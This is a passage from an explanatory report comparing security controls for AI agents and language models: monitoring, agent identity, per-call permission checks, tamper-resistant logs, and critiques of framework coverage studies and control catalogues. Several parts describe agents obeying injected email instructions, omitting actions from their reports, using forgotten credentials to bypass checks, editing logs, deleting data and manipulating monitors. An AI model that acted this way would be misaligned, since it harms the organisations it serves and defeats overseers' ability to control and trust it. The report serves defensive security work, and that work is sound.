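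The word "implicit" broadens the definition. The Philadelphia tip broke none of the listed instructions, but an operator could argue that a ban on false reports to the police was implied. Whether the tip was "significant" is also debatable, since it went into a spam folder.

On monitoring, the agencies recommend that operators:

- define what each agent may do, and watch the model, the agent software, the host computer and the network
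- keep agents away from the monitoring processes and their logs
- plant canaries, such as a fake file or password that no task needs, so that any use of one raises an alarm
- attack their own monitors to test them, and treat the agent's output as something that might manipulate a monitor.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, objects that these four layers omit identity. Here identity means the keys, tokens and access grants through which an agent reaches other systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the layers do omit identity, and that can matter. If an agent finds a forgotten key and uses it from another machine, the logs of its own software or host may not show this, but the system that issued or accepted the key would have a record.

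The document addresses identity in prevention and response, so the objection applies only to detection, where its coverage of identity is weak. According to the National Law Review, the agencies call for least privilege before an incident, revoking any credentials the agent accessed as part of the response, and checking that permission restrictions work before a restart. ExecutiveGov notes that the document also refers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. To improve detection, a company that adopts the practices should add logs from its identity provider and from the systems its agents use.

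Those logs would not be enough by themselves. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that conventional network, endpoint and identity monitoring may all miss an agent's unauthorised actions. For example, such monitoring might miss an agent sending a stolen contract under a valid identity.

### An identity for each agent

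NIST began work on this problem in February 2026 with the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks organisations how they use agents, which risks worry them and what support they see for new protocols such as MCP, and proposes a demonstration project. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* summarises the premise that a company should treat an agent as an identifiable entity, not as anonymous automation under a shared credential. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk on NIST's next steps, that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The paper does not provide a control that an assessor can check.

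The company would give each assistant its own cryptographic key and an entry in a register listing its owner, purpose and permitted tools. When an assistant works for an employee, it would receive a token that identifies both of them, so the mail log would show that the assistant sent a message on the employee's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing any agent or key that is not in the register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running.

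Tokens can also be short-lived and hard to use if stolen. An ordinary token works for anyone who copies it. NIST recommends methods that tie the token to a private key. The agent signs each request with that key, and the receiving system rejects a token that arrives without the right signature.

Separate identities also make it easier to stop an agent. If the assistant uses the employee's password, the company has to lock out the employee too. If 40 assistants share a key, revoking it stops all 40. Disconnecting one computer may not stop all of an agent's work, because the agent may have started tasks in other services that keep running. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to list their agents' keys, service accounts and delegated permissions before anything goes wrong.

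Identifying an agent does not show whether anyone wanted a particular action. An assistant that obeys a hostile email still acts under its own correct identity. An identity scheme also covers only the systems that require it. The Philadelphia police, for example, accept tips from the public without a login. NIST concedes that consumer services may struggle to tell an agent from a person.

### Permission for every call

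An agent with its own identity can still have far too much access. To limit it, the company can check each tool call separately and refuse anything that no rule allows. For the reply to the supplier, this would work as follows:

1. The assistant proposes a call. The request to a policy service includes the assistant's identity, the employee's identity, the task, the tool and the input values.
2. The policy service looks for a rule that permits this combination. One rule might allow replies to an address that is already in the conversation, without attachments from the contracts folder.
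3. If no rule matches, or if the service is out of order, the answer is no.
4. If a rule matches, the service issues a credential that works for this call and expires within minutes.
5. The mail system checks the credential and sends the message. The policy service records its decision, including any refusal.

The joint guidance recommends deciding on each request centrally and requiring new cryptographic proof before every privileged call. This removes the stale approval that let the attacker into the customer support system. These checks would also have blocked the PocketOS deletion, unless a rule allowed it.

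If only the agent software consults the policy service, a script that calls the mail system directly can avoid the check. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a vulnerability or find an abandoned credential to reach its goal. The receiving system, or a gateway that all traffic has to cross, therefore needs to accept only the short-lived credential, because a forgotten API key that still works would let an agent bypass the check.

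Checking each tool call may add little delay. If a check takes 20 milliseconds, a task with 50 tool calls takes one second longer. Writing the rules is harder, because the company has to anticipate what a useful assistant will need to do. Rules that are too strict lead to many requests for exceptions, and broad exceptions recreate the original problem. As with information flow enforcement, a rule can also test only what software can measure, such as a recipient, a file label or a sum of money.

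The company could ask the employee to approve whatever the rules don't cover. NIST cautions against relying on this too heavily, because people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. Attackers exploit this habit by sending a victim repeated login requests until the victim accepts one. The Australian Signals Directorate still wants human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as deleting critical records. These positions are compatible if requests are rare. The joint guidance adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

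### Logs that the agent cannot change

An agent's report of what it did is weak evidence because it may be wrong, and an attacker may have told the agent to leave something out, as in the prompt injection competition described earlier. The agent software's log is better evidence, but an agent with broad access to the computer might be able to edit it. The joint guidance recommends running agents without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

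The receiving system's log has the advantage that another program writes it, on another machine. The company can compare it with the agent software's log:

- If the mail system sent a message for which the agent software has no tool call, the agent may have gone around its software, or somebody else may have its credential.
- If the agent software shows a message that the mail system never sent, the tool failed or returned a false result.
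- If both logs agree but the employee never asked for the message, the cause is probably in the text that the model read.

Only a saved transcript can confirm the last of these, so the receiving system's log cannot replace the agent software's. The October practices call for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which investigators can reconstruct the agent's steps. They also call for keeping rejected tool calls, since ten refused attempts to open personnel files are worth investigating even though they did no damage.

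AU-11 (Audit Record Retention) also leaves the organisation to decide how long to keep these records. The police in Philadelphia learned of the false tip 81 days after it arrived. With a 90-day limit, they would have had nine days left to find and preserve their own record. With the same limit, a victim of the January break-in would have lost its logs months before anyone knew to look.

Keeping full transcripts for longer is also risky, because they contain the emails and contracts that the agent read. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the October practices with their retention schedules and their duty to minimise personal data before an incident occurs. One compromise is to delete the full text after a few months but keep the identities, times, tools, recipients and outcomes for longer. The remaining records would still show that the assistant sent a message to a stranger,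 but they might not show why.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt SP 800-61, its guide to incident response, and may update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. The planned work on logs would cover events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data, and forensic evidence.

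## How large is the gap when researchers measure it?

Published estimates range from no gap to a gap covering most of the risks, because researchers count different things. One audit reports that a leading AI framework leaves 69% of identified risks unaddressed, while a 2026 thesis matches controls in SP 800-53 to every listed threat to language models. Both results come from reading documents, so they don't show how many controls would fail in an actual attack, such as when a company's AI assistant opens a malicious email.

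### An audit of three AI frameworks

The 69% figure comes from Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, who audited three documents:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0), voluntary guidance from 2023 on managing the risks of AI systems
- the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator
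- the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a 2020 list of questions that organisations can ask about their own systems.

None of these is a control catalogue like SP 800-53. They are broader and mostly less specific.

Five researchers separately read each document line by line. They recorded a "security concern" wherever a recommendation or policy could compromise security if an organisation followed it as written, and dropped any concern they could not all agree on. Madhavan and colleagues measured the researchers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.84 for the ICO toolkit, 0.88 for the AI RMF and 0.90 for ALTAI.

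Four outside experts then reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the most serious. A concern stood if at least three of them accepted it, and the review removed twelve. Nobody knows how many of the unreviewed concerns the experts would have rejected.

The audit ended with 136 concerns, sorted by cause:

| Cause | AI RMF | ICO toolkit | ALTAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process | 32 | 9 | 19 | 60 |
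| Ambiguous specification | 20 | 8 | 5 | 33 |
| Data vulnerability | 16 | 11 | 4 | 31 |
| Unenforceable control | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 78 | 30 | 28 | 136 |

The first two causes account for 93 concerns, or 68%, where a document leaves out steps or uses vague terms. The AI RMF, for example, refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. Most of the audit's concerns are therefore closest to an untailored control, where guidance exists but does not specify what an organisation should do.

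### How the audit's scores work

Each concern has a risk score:

risk score = probability × impact

Probability runs from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and impact from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), so the highest possible score is 20.

**Example – An optional data map**

The ICO toolkit suggests, but does not require, that organisations map how data flows through a system. If an auditor judges that leaving this optional is likely (4) to lead to a partial data breach, a moderate impact (2), the risk score is 4 × 2 = 8. This combination is high risk under the audit's written rule, but the risk matrix in the paper's appendix puts it one level lower.

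Madhavan and colleagues combine the scores into four metrics:

| Metric | Calculation | AI RMF | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index | Average risk score | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | High and extremely high concerns, divided by all concerns | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Each cause's share of the total risk score, averaged over the causes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
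| Attack Vector Potential Index | Each cause's share of the concerns times its share of the risk, added up | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Madhavan and colleagues base their headline results on the gap percentage, which is the share of concerns that the auditors rated as serious. They report that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO toolkit remain unresolved. The formula measures neither of these, and it has no term for risks that a framework handles well. An excellent document with only four concerns, three of them serious, would have a gap of 75%, the same as ALTAI.

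The last two metrics are no more informative about security. Shares always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes (0.25 for four, 0.33 for three). The Attack Vector Potential Index rises when concerns cluster under one cause. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns are under-defined processes. Its score does not mean that anyone found more ways to attack a system that follows it.

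The published percentages also conflict with the paper's counts. The text lists 49 serious concerns out of 78 for the AI RMF (63%), 19 out of 30 for the ICO toolkit (63%) and 17 out of 28 for ALTAI (61%), which makes the three documents almost level. The combination in the example above may explain the discrepancy, since it is the only one that the written rule and the matrix classify differently.

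Madhavan and colleagues revised *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* in July 2025 and kept the headline figures. However, the discussion section of the revised paper gives the AI RMF a gap of 56.41%, and one table swaps the counts for the AI RMF and ALTAI. The 69% and 80% figures are therefore too unreliable to quote as measures of coverage.

### What the audit does establish

The list of concerns is more useful than the percentages. It shows that three well-known frameworks often leave organisations to work out the details, and several auditors independently picked out the same passages. But high agreement does not show that following those passages would lead to a breach, because the auditors judged probability and impact from the text without examining organisations that used the frameworks.

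Some concerns have little to do with security in the usual sense. Madhavan and colleagues illustrate ALTAI's under-defined processes with the algorithm that predicted UK students' grades in 2020. Many people considered the grades unfair, but nobody had attacked the system.

Madhavan and colleagues also concede that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to impose strict security controls. They criticise organisations that rely on such documents for security anyway. The gap is real for those organisations, but security controls are outside the documents' scope, so the remedy may be to use a security catalogue as well, rather than to rewrite ALTAI.

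It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to AI. In 2020 Stevens and colleagues used a similar method on three conventional digital security standards and found 148 issues. Vague wording is common in standards, partly because one text has to suit many organisations. SP 800-53 addresses this with blanks that each organisation must fill in and an assessor can check.

The audit is also out of date. It ran from May 2023 to May 2024, and NIST published the Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI RMF, in July 2024.

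### Threats to groups of agents

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) instead started with a list of threats and checked which frameworks address them. They studied systems in which several agents share memory and pass work to one another. The company would have such a system if its mail assistant could hand invoices to a second agent that pays them.

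Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter technical description of these systems, then had a generative AI model search it for threats. The model produced about 1,700 candidates, and a professional certified in agentic AI did the first review. The final list had 193 main threats in nine categories. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks on each threat using a three-point scale, and set an average of 2 as the minimum they would expect.

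The frameworks fell well short of full coverage. They averaged 1.231 for threats from non-determinism, meaning that agents can behave differently on each run, and 1.340 for data leakage. Five threats received no coverage from any framework. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) did best for agent development and operation.

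OWASP's 65.3% is hard to interpret, because Nguyen and colleagues also say that no framework covers a majority of any single category. Both statements could be true if the percentage is an average score divided by the maximum of 3. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96. If the lowest score is 1, a framework that covered none of the threats would still get 33%.

Nguyen and colleagues also built the list in a way that lowers the scores. They told the model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI systems, including those in the AI RMF and other NIST publications. This suits a study of new threats, but it excludes much of what older frameworks cover before the scoring starts. The low averages show that the frameworks do not yet adequately cover multi-agent systems, but they do not measure what share of all AI risks the frameworks miss.

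Overlapping threats are another problem. At least five entries describe the same weakness, that a user cannot see which tools an agent is running, across five kinds of interface. This weakness can count once or five times, depending on how the researchers group the entries.

### Models supplied as a service

The company probably sends requests to a language model provider, or to a reseller that passes them on, rather than running its own model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, compared seven groups of frameworks and laws with six security goals for this arrangement. They counted a goal as covered if a framework listed concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partly covered if the framework dealt with it only through general governance or a neighbouring topic.

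The table gives the ratings of two groups on five of the goals.

| Goal | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | AI RMF with Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays confidential | Covered | Partly covered |
| Users' data and training data stay confidential | Covered | Covered |
| The model behaves as its policies require | Covered | Covered |
| Customers get the model they pay for and a correct bill | Partly covered | Partly covered |
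| The service stays available and nobody runs up its costs | Covered | Not covered |

NIST's documents also cover the sixth goal, accountability, through actions on tracing where content came from. The EU AI Act only partly covers the first four goals, mainly because its security articles are limited to high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Zhou and colleagues found one gap in all seven groups. No framework requires that customers be able to verify which model answered a request or how many tokens they used. This matters for security as well as cost. Suppose the company tests its assistant against prompt injection, and the reseller later switches to a cheaper model that is easier to manipulate. The test results would no longer apply, and the company might never find out. Zhou and colleagues note that some real services deviate from the models they advertise.

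NIST's framework does much better in the study by Zhou and colleagues than in the audit by Madhavan and colleagues, partly because Zhou and colleagues include the Generative AI Profile and partly because a framework can earn a "covered" rating by listing a threat, even if no control exists to stop it. Zhou and colleagues also reviewed 20 defences meant to keep a model's behaviour within its policies. Only five came with a full test against attackers who adapt to the defence, and eight had no such test.

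Customers also cannot adopt some existing controls on their own. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect customers against a dishonest or curious provider, and adopting any of them requires the provider's cooperation.

### Threats that nobody looks up

A company can only look for controls against threats it knows about. Many companies find threats by threat modelling, a structured search of a system's design for ways to attack it. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried three threat modelling techniques on a small company's system that uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports.

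The researchers compared the results with the OWASP Top 10, of which nine categories applied. The two best techniques found threats in four of the nine. The third found threats in three and missed prompt injection, although the system reads emails from outsiders. None of the techniques identified supply chain threats or excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs.

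The study covered only one system, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had to decide which OWASP category each threat belonged to. But all three techniques take AI into account, so a company that uses an older one may well find fewer threats. Its catalogue could then contain a suitable control that nobody selects because nobody has identified the threat.

### Why a crosswalk can show full coverage

The most favourable result for SP 800-53 comes from a crosswalk in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026). The crosswalk lists 17 threats to language models and matches each to at least one family of NIST controls, with examples, so coverage by that count is 100%.

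Maloyan advises organisations to choose specific controls through a risk assessment, and does not say that the controls stop the threats. The table below lists six of the 17 rows and adds a judgement of whether the controls stop each threat, based on how the attacks work.

| Threat | Maloyan's example controls | Would they stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | SI-10, AC-6, AC-3 | No. Input validation misses ordinary language, and access limits only reduce the damage |
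| Model inversion | AC-3, AC-4, PT-3, PT-4 | Not if the attacker may use the model. PT-3 and PT-4 concern the purposes of processing and people's consent |
| Membership inference | PT-3, SI-4, AU-6 | No, but monitoring might reveal a suspicious series of queries |
| Training-data extraction | PT-3, AC-3, AU-6 | Not if the attacker may use the model |
| Data poisoning | SI-7, SR-3, SR-6 | Partly. Integrity checks can detect later tampering, but not examples that were false from the start |
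| Model theft | AC-3, AC-4, SC-28, IA-2 | Partly. They protect the parameter file, but an authorised user can still train an imitation on the model's answers |

All six threats have a matching control, but none of these controls reliably stops the attack, and only two stop a substantial part of it. Some of the other rows have stronger matches. For example, Maloyan matches denial of service to SC-5, a denial-of-service control.

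Maloyan's table also omits differential privacy (SI-19(6)), a control that would help against inversion, membership inference and extraction. It lists SI-19 only under bias amplification, where a model exaggerates biases in its training data. An organisation that copied the examples could ask people for consent and review its logs without considering the one control in the catalogue that offers a mathematical guarantee.

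A tool from RAND, a US research organisation, has a similar problem. It lists encryption in transit as a control against model inversion, membership inference and training-data extraction, on the grounds that encryption protects sensitive information from interception. But these attacks usually come from the person at the other end of the connection, not from an eavesdropper.

RAND also lists a control that checks the model's outputs, where the leak happens, for sensitive information. It matches this control to inversion and membership inference but not to training-data extraction, although it lists the broader threat of sensitive information disclosure. A reader who looked up extraction by name in that part of the tool would find encryption but not the output check.

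Crosswalks are still a quick way to find missing controls if the list of threats is complete. Maloyan's list has no entry for data leaking through the updates in federated learning, so a crosswalk based on it cannot find that SP 800-53 lacks a control requiring secure aggregation. The same caution applies when a catalogue's publisher reports coverage from its own crosswalks, as the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry group) does.

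### The same system with three different gaps

The size of the measured gap can depend more on what researchers count than on which catalogue they choose. Suppose the company lists ten threats to its assistant. Its catalogue has a related control for nine of them, and six of those controls come with guidance on applying them to AI. The company implements all nine, then hires testers to attack the assistant, and three of the controls stop the attack they are meant for.

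The company could truthfully report a gap of 10%, 40% or 70%. The 10% figure counts only missing controls, as a crosswalk does. The 40% figure also counts untailored controls, a problem similar to most of the concerns that Madhavan and colleagues recorded. The 70% figure counts every threat that still gets through, including those where the control is ineffective. The company could also reduce any of these figures by declaring some threats out of scope.

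To decide whether to let the assistant read outside mail, the company needs the third figure. No framework comparison described here provides it, because the researchers scored texts and did not attack systems that had the controls in place.

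## What do the AI-specific catalogues add?

The AI-specific catalogues have controls for prompt injection and for agents' tool calls, and some require testers to attack the system regularly. They add less protection against the recovery of training data. None of the four compared in detail below has a control aimed at leakage or sabotage in federated learning.

### Who wrote them, and who has to follow them

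All six of the main catalogues are voluntary, although a customer can demand one of them in a contract.

| Catalogue | Author | Intended users | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix (AICM) | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group | Model, cloud and application providers, and their customers | Self-assessment or third-party certification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Yes, for the organisation's management system |
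| AIC4 | BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency | Providers of AI services in the cloud | An auditor's report, not a certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup | Companies that sell AI agents | Yes, after a third-party audit |
| AI Exchange | OWASP | Anyone who builds or uses AI | No |
| Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | Google | Organisations that create models or use them | No |

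ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. Its Annex A lists 38 controls for areas such as policies, impact assessments, data and event logs. A certificate shows that an organisation manages AI in an orderly way, but not that a particular model resists attack. OWASP's *General controls* rates the standard as fully covering AI governance, but notes that it does not go into how to train models, trace data, or decide when engineers may use sensitive data. Under Annex A, the company would have to make somebody responsible for its mail assistant and keep event logs, but it would still have to choose its own defences against a hostile email.

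In 2021, BSI published AIC4, which extends C5, its cloud security catalogue, with criteria on subjects such as robustness, data quality and bias. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so AIC4 can cover the attack only under a broader heading.

AIUC-1 is the most specialised of the six. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says it is presented as a "SOC 2 for AI agents" (SOC 2 is a widely used type of audit report on a supplier's security). It has more than 50 controls in six domains and leaves general IT security to existing standards. AIUC also insures AI agents. It profits if buyers trust its certificate, but it presumably loses money when an insured agent causes damage, which gives it a reason to make the audit demanding.

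### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. It has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, four more objectives than the first version (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It contains everything in the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so much of it is ordinary cloud security, including physical access to data centres and the protection of cables.

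The one entirely new domain is Model Security, with 13 controls. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists the domain among the changes in version 1.1, but Bregkou, who works for the Alliance, dates it to the first version in 2025. The 13 controls cover:

- documentation of the model (three controls)
- checks on model files, such as scanning them, comparing cryptographic hashes and verifying signatures (four)
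- analysis of adversarial attacks and hardening against them (two)
- the training pipeline, performance monitoring, model failures and the risks of open models (one each).

Most of this helps against someone who tampers with a model file or inserts malicious code into it. Bregkou lists prompt injection among the threats the domain addresses, but the matrix's most specific control for it is in another domain, Application and Interface Security.

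The Cloud Security Alliance assigns controls to five roles: model provider, cloud provider, application provider, AI customer, and the "orchestrated service provider" that connects models to applications. The company is at least an AI customer, because it buys access to a model. For customers, the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) treat the security of training mainly as due diligence. The auditor checks whether the company has reviewed its supplier's contracts, certificates and audit reports. If the company fine-tunes a model on staff email, the auditor also has to examine its own training procedures. If it described itself only as a customer and forgot to mention the fine-tuning, the audit would be much less thorough than its risks require.

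An organisation can show that it follows the matrix through a scheme called STAR for AI. For Level 1, it answers a 320-question questionnaire and publishes the result in the Alliance's registry. Level 2 requires a third-party audit.

The Alliance also plans an annex that would extend the matrix to catastrophic risks. Nobody can be audited against it until the Alliance publishes the annex's controls.

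### Coverage of the four risks

The table covers the four catalogues that list individual safeguards and were written with language models in mind. "Explicit" means that an entry targets the risk specifically. "General" means that an entry targets something broader, but an organisation could apply it to the risk.

| Risk | AICM | AIUC-1 | AI Exchange | SAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
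| Recovery of training data | General control only | General control only | Explicit | General control only |
| Leakage and sabotage in federated learning | General control only | None | General control only | General control only |
| Unmonitored tool use | Explicit | Explicit | General control only | Explicit |

An explicit control can still be weak, so the wording matters more than the label.

**Prompt injection**

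The matrix's control AIS-15 requires mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the system's own instructions. This targets the right weakness, but nobody knows how to make a model draw that distinction reliably, and the guidance recommends weaker measures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) suggest marking the parts of a prompt with labels such as "###USER###", using standard templates, and running automated checks that the labels are there. They also call for tests with adversarial inputs.

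Labels of this kind make injection harder but don't prevent it. The audit guidelines for customers include a test of whether the model resists attempts to override its instructions, but only "if applicable", and they place those attempts in the user's input. An auditor who followed the step literally would test for direct injection and miss indirect injection, such as malicious instructions in an email.

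AIS-09, the matrix's input validation control, is more useful in practice. It resembles SI-10 in NIST's catalogue, except that its text refers to adversarial patterns rather than malformed input. The main difference is in its audit steps, which require regular red teaming (simulated attacks by testers), evidence that the company acted on the findings, and metrics for how well the validation works.

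**Example – An audit of the mail assistant**

An auditor finds that the company's software puts labels around every incoming email, as the guidance for AIS-15 suggests. The company's report for AIS-09 shows that testers sent the assistant 200 hostile emails and six worked. The company has since blocked those six and written a plan for the next test. The auditor can confirm that the company carried out each step, but can't check the result against a limit because AIS-09 sets no acceptable success rate for attacks.

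AIUC-1 relies on testing too. *What is AIUC-1*, a summary by the consultancy CompliancePoint, describes a programme of adversarial tests that covers prompt injection, and monitoring to detect and respond to attacks. Bregkou counts AIS-15 among the controls that AIUC-1 lacks. This gap may matter less than it appears to, because an organisation learns more about its risk by testing its agent against hostile emails than by only confirming that the labels are in place.

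Google's *Controls* matches each of SAIF's 24 controls to risks and states whether model creators, model consumers or both can apply it. It lists three controls for prompt injection: validating input, validating output, and training and testing models against adversarial prompts. Output validation is a sensible addition, since a working filter on outgoing links could have stopped EchoLeak. However, most of the controls are only a sentence long, so they are closer to a checklist of topics than to requirements an assessor could test.

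**Recovery of training data**

OWASP's AI Exchange is the only one of the four with entries named after these attacks. A copy hosted by EXIN, an IT exam provider, has one heading for sensitive data in a model's output and another for model inversion and membership inference. Its controls include handling sensitive output and choosing a smaller model, so an organisation that looks up the attack can find a relevant safeguard.

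The closest control in the AI Controls Matrix is DSP-22, which requires organisations to use privacy-enhancing technologies for training data, according to their risk and privacy assessments. The audit guidelines give differential privacy as an example. The audit steps cover documented use cases, performance measures, staff training, software updates and independent penetration tests, but none requires a value for ε, so DSP-22 has the same weakness as NIST's SI-19(6).

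The matrix's deletion controls also follow the older pattern. DSP-02 requires secure disposal of data from storage media, so that nobody can recover it by forensic means. The audit steps for DSP-16, on retention, extend the company's policies to model inputs, outputs, training logs and prompt history, but do not mention the trained parameters. In the earlier example of the deleted complaint, HR could satisfy both controls and the assistant could still repeat the complaint's wording.

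SAIF has a similar control for privacy-enhancing technologies, which Google maps to "Sensitive Data Disclosure". That risk is broader than the recovery of training data, but the control's text covers minimising, de-identifying or restricting personal data used in training, so it would not protect a confidential contract that contained no personal data. AIUC-1 requires safeguards against leaks of company secrets and against leaks of personal data through an agent's outputs and logs. These safeguards apply whether the data came from training or from a document the agent had just opened, but like any output filter, they act only on what the agent produces.

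**Federated learning**

The Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines mention federated learning, like differential privacy, as a privacy-enhancing technology that can satisfy DSP-22. The AI Exchange also lists it as a safeguard, with the warning about partial leaks reported earlier. *General controls* suggests that organisations consider it when training data is confidential and spread over several places. SAIF's list does not name it, and it falls outside the scope of AIUC-1, which is about agents in use.

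The twelve companies that share a mail assistant could therefore count federated learning as an implemented control, even though it is also a source of risk. The audit steps for DSP-22 call for continuous monitoring of such technologies and for independent penetration tests, in which a good tester might try to reconstruct emails from the updates. But the steps don't mention that attack, secure aggregation or batch size, and an auditor unfamiliar with the research would have little reason to ask about them.

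The matrix's controls against sabotage fit federated learning poorly. DSP-21 requires organisations to prevent and detect data poisoning, and DSP-23 requires them to check training data for consistency and track its versions. An auditor can examine a single company's dataset, but nobody in a federation can see all the data. DSP-21 could still justify limiting each participant's influence as a technical measure against poisoning, but readers would have to infer this from a control written for data held in one place.

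**Tool use**

The new catalogues add the most here. IAM-18 in the AI Controls Matrix tailors NIST's least privilege control, AC-6, to agents by requiring organisations to restrict an agent to the tools it needs for the task at hand. AIS-13 requires organisations to run tools and plugins in isolated environments, and its audit steps include logging what happens in those environments and looking for unusual behaviour. LOG-16 requires organisations to log all model outputs, and auditors are to check that any output that triggers an action can be traced.

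AIS-11 is vaguer. The whole control is to "establish security boundaries for agents", and details such as separate limits for testing and live use are in the implementation guidelines. The audit steps also do not always match the control. The first audit step for customers under IAM-18 checks whether models respect users' consent preferences, which has little to do with an agent's tools, so the assistant could pass it while holding permission to delete every mailbox in the company.

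AIUC-1 goes further on testing. Its mandatory control D004, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether the agent carries out unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope. According to MCP Shield, a security vendor, the second-quarter 2026 update also applies authorisation, validation and logging more directly to tool calls, and agents are expected to connect only to approved MCP servers. Quarterly tests suit agents better than annual ones because suppliers can change the model at any time, but a model that gets worse the day after a test could still run for three months before the next one.

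SAIF's Agent Observability control logs an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning so that they can be audited. Another control, Agent Permissions, would adapt the agent's access to each request, so an assistant that is only summarising mail could not send any. A third requires the user to approve any action that changes their data or is taken on their behalf. Applied literally, this third control would require the company's employees to approve every email the assistant sends, with the risk, described earlier, that they stop reading what they approve.

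OWASP's governance advice says organisations should set boundaries for agents by defining levels of oversight and listing prohibited autonomous actions, and should enforce these in technical policy. Its monitoring entry covers the use of AI models in general.

A catalogue does not have to be specific to AI to include such a control. The Secure Controls Framework, a general catalogue with 1,534 controls, has one for agents called *Tool & API Invocation Controls*. It requires mechanisms to authenticate, authorise, validate and monitor every tool call, including limits on how often an agent may make them. This control would have been more useful against the PocketOS deletion than most of the 13 controls in the Alliance's Model Security domain.

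### What the Alliance's crosswalk measures

Bregkou also reports how far five other frameworks cover the matrix's 247 controls:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The crosswalk counts the controls that the Alliance's matrix has and the other frameworks lack, but not the reverse. If all ten controls in a short catalogue also appear in a list of 100, the catalogue has 90 full gaps when measured against the list, while the list has none when measured against the catalogue. These counts don't measure which one is better at stopping attacks.

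Many of the gaps are also deliberate. Of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps, 97 are controls for matters such as buildings, staff and business continuity, which it leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and similar standards. That leaves seven full gaps among the other 150 controls, or about 5%. Only one of the seven, AIS-15, relates directly to one of the four risks. The others include safe file formats for models, the relevance of training data, tests of the incident response plan, and a list of the components in a service.

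The NIST documents are similar. They cover governance and risk, and NIST's SP 800-53 already covers infrastructure. A US agency that used all of these documents together would have far fewer than 110 gaps, but the crosswalk has no column for that combination.

The small number of gaps for AIC4 needs to be interpreted as carefully as the large numbers. The matrix has at least five controls on agents, prompts, tool sandboxes and caches in generative AI. AIC4 dates from 2021, before companies widely used any of these, yet it has only three full gaps. The Alliance must therefore have counted at least two of the five controls as fully or partly covered. AIC4 probably scores well mainly because it builds on C5, which has many of the same cloud controls as the matrix. A provider with a clean AIC4 report could still have no control to stop its assistant from following instructions in an email.

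Bregkou acknowledges most of these limits and attributes the large gaps for the NIST documents and the AI Act to differences in purpose. The crosswalk works well for a company that already follows one of the five frameworks and wants to know which of the Alliance's controls would be new to it. It is much less suitable for choosing between the frameworks.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

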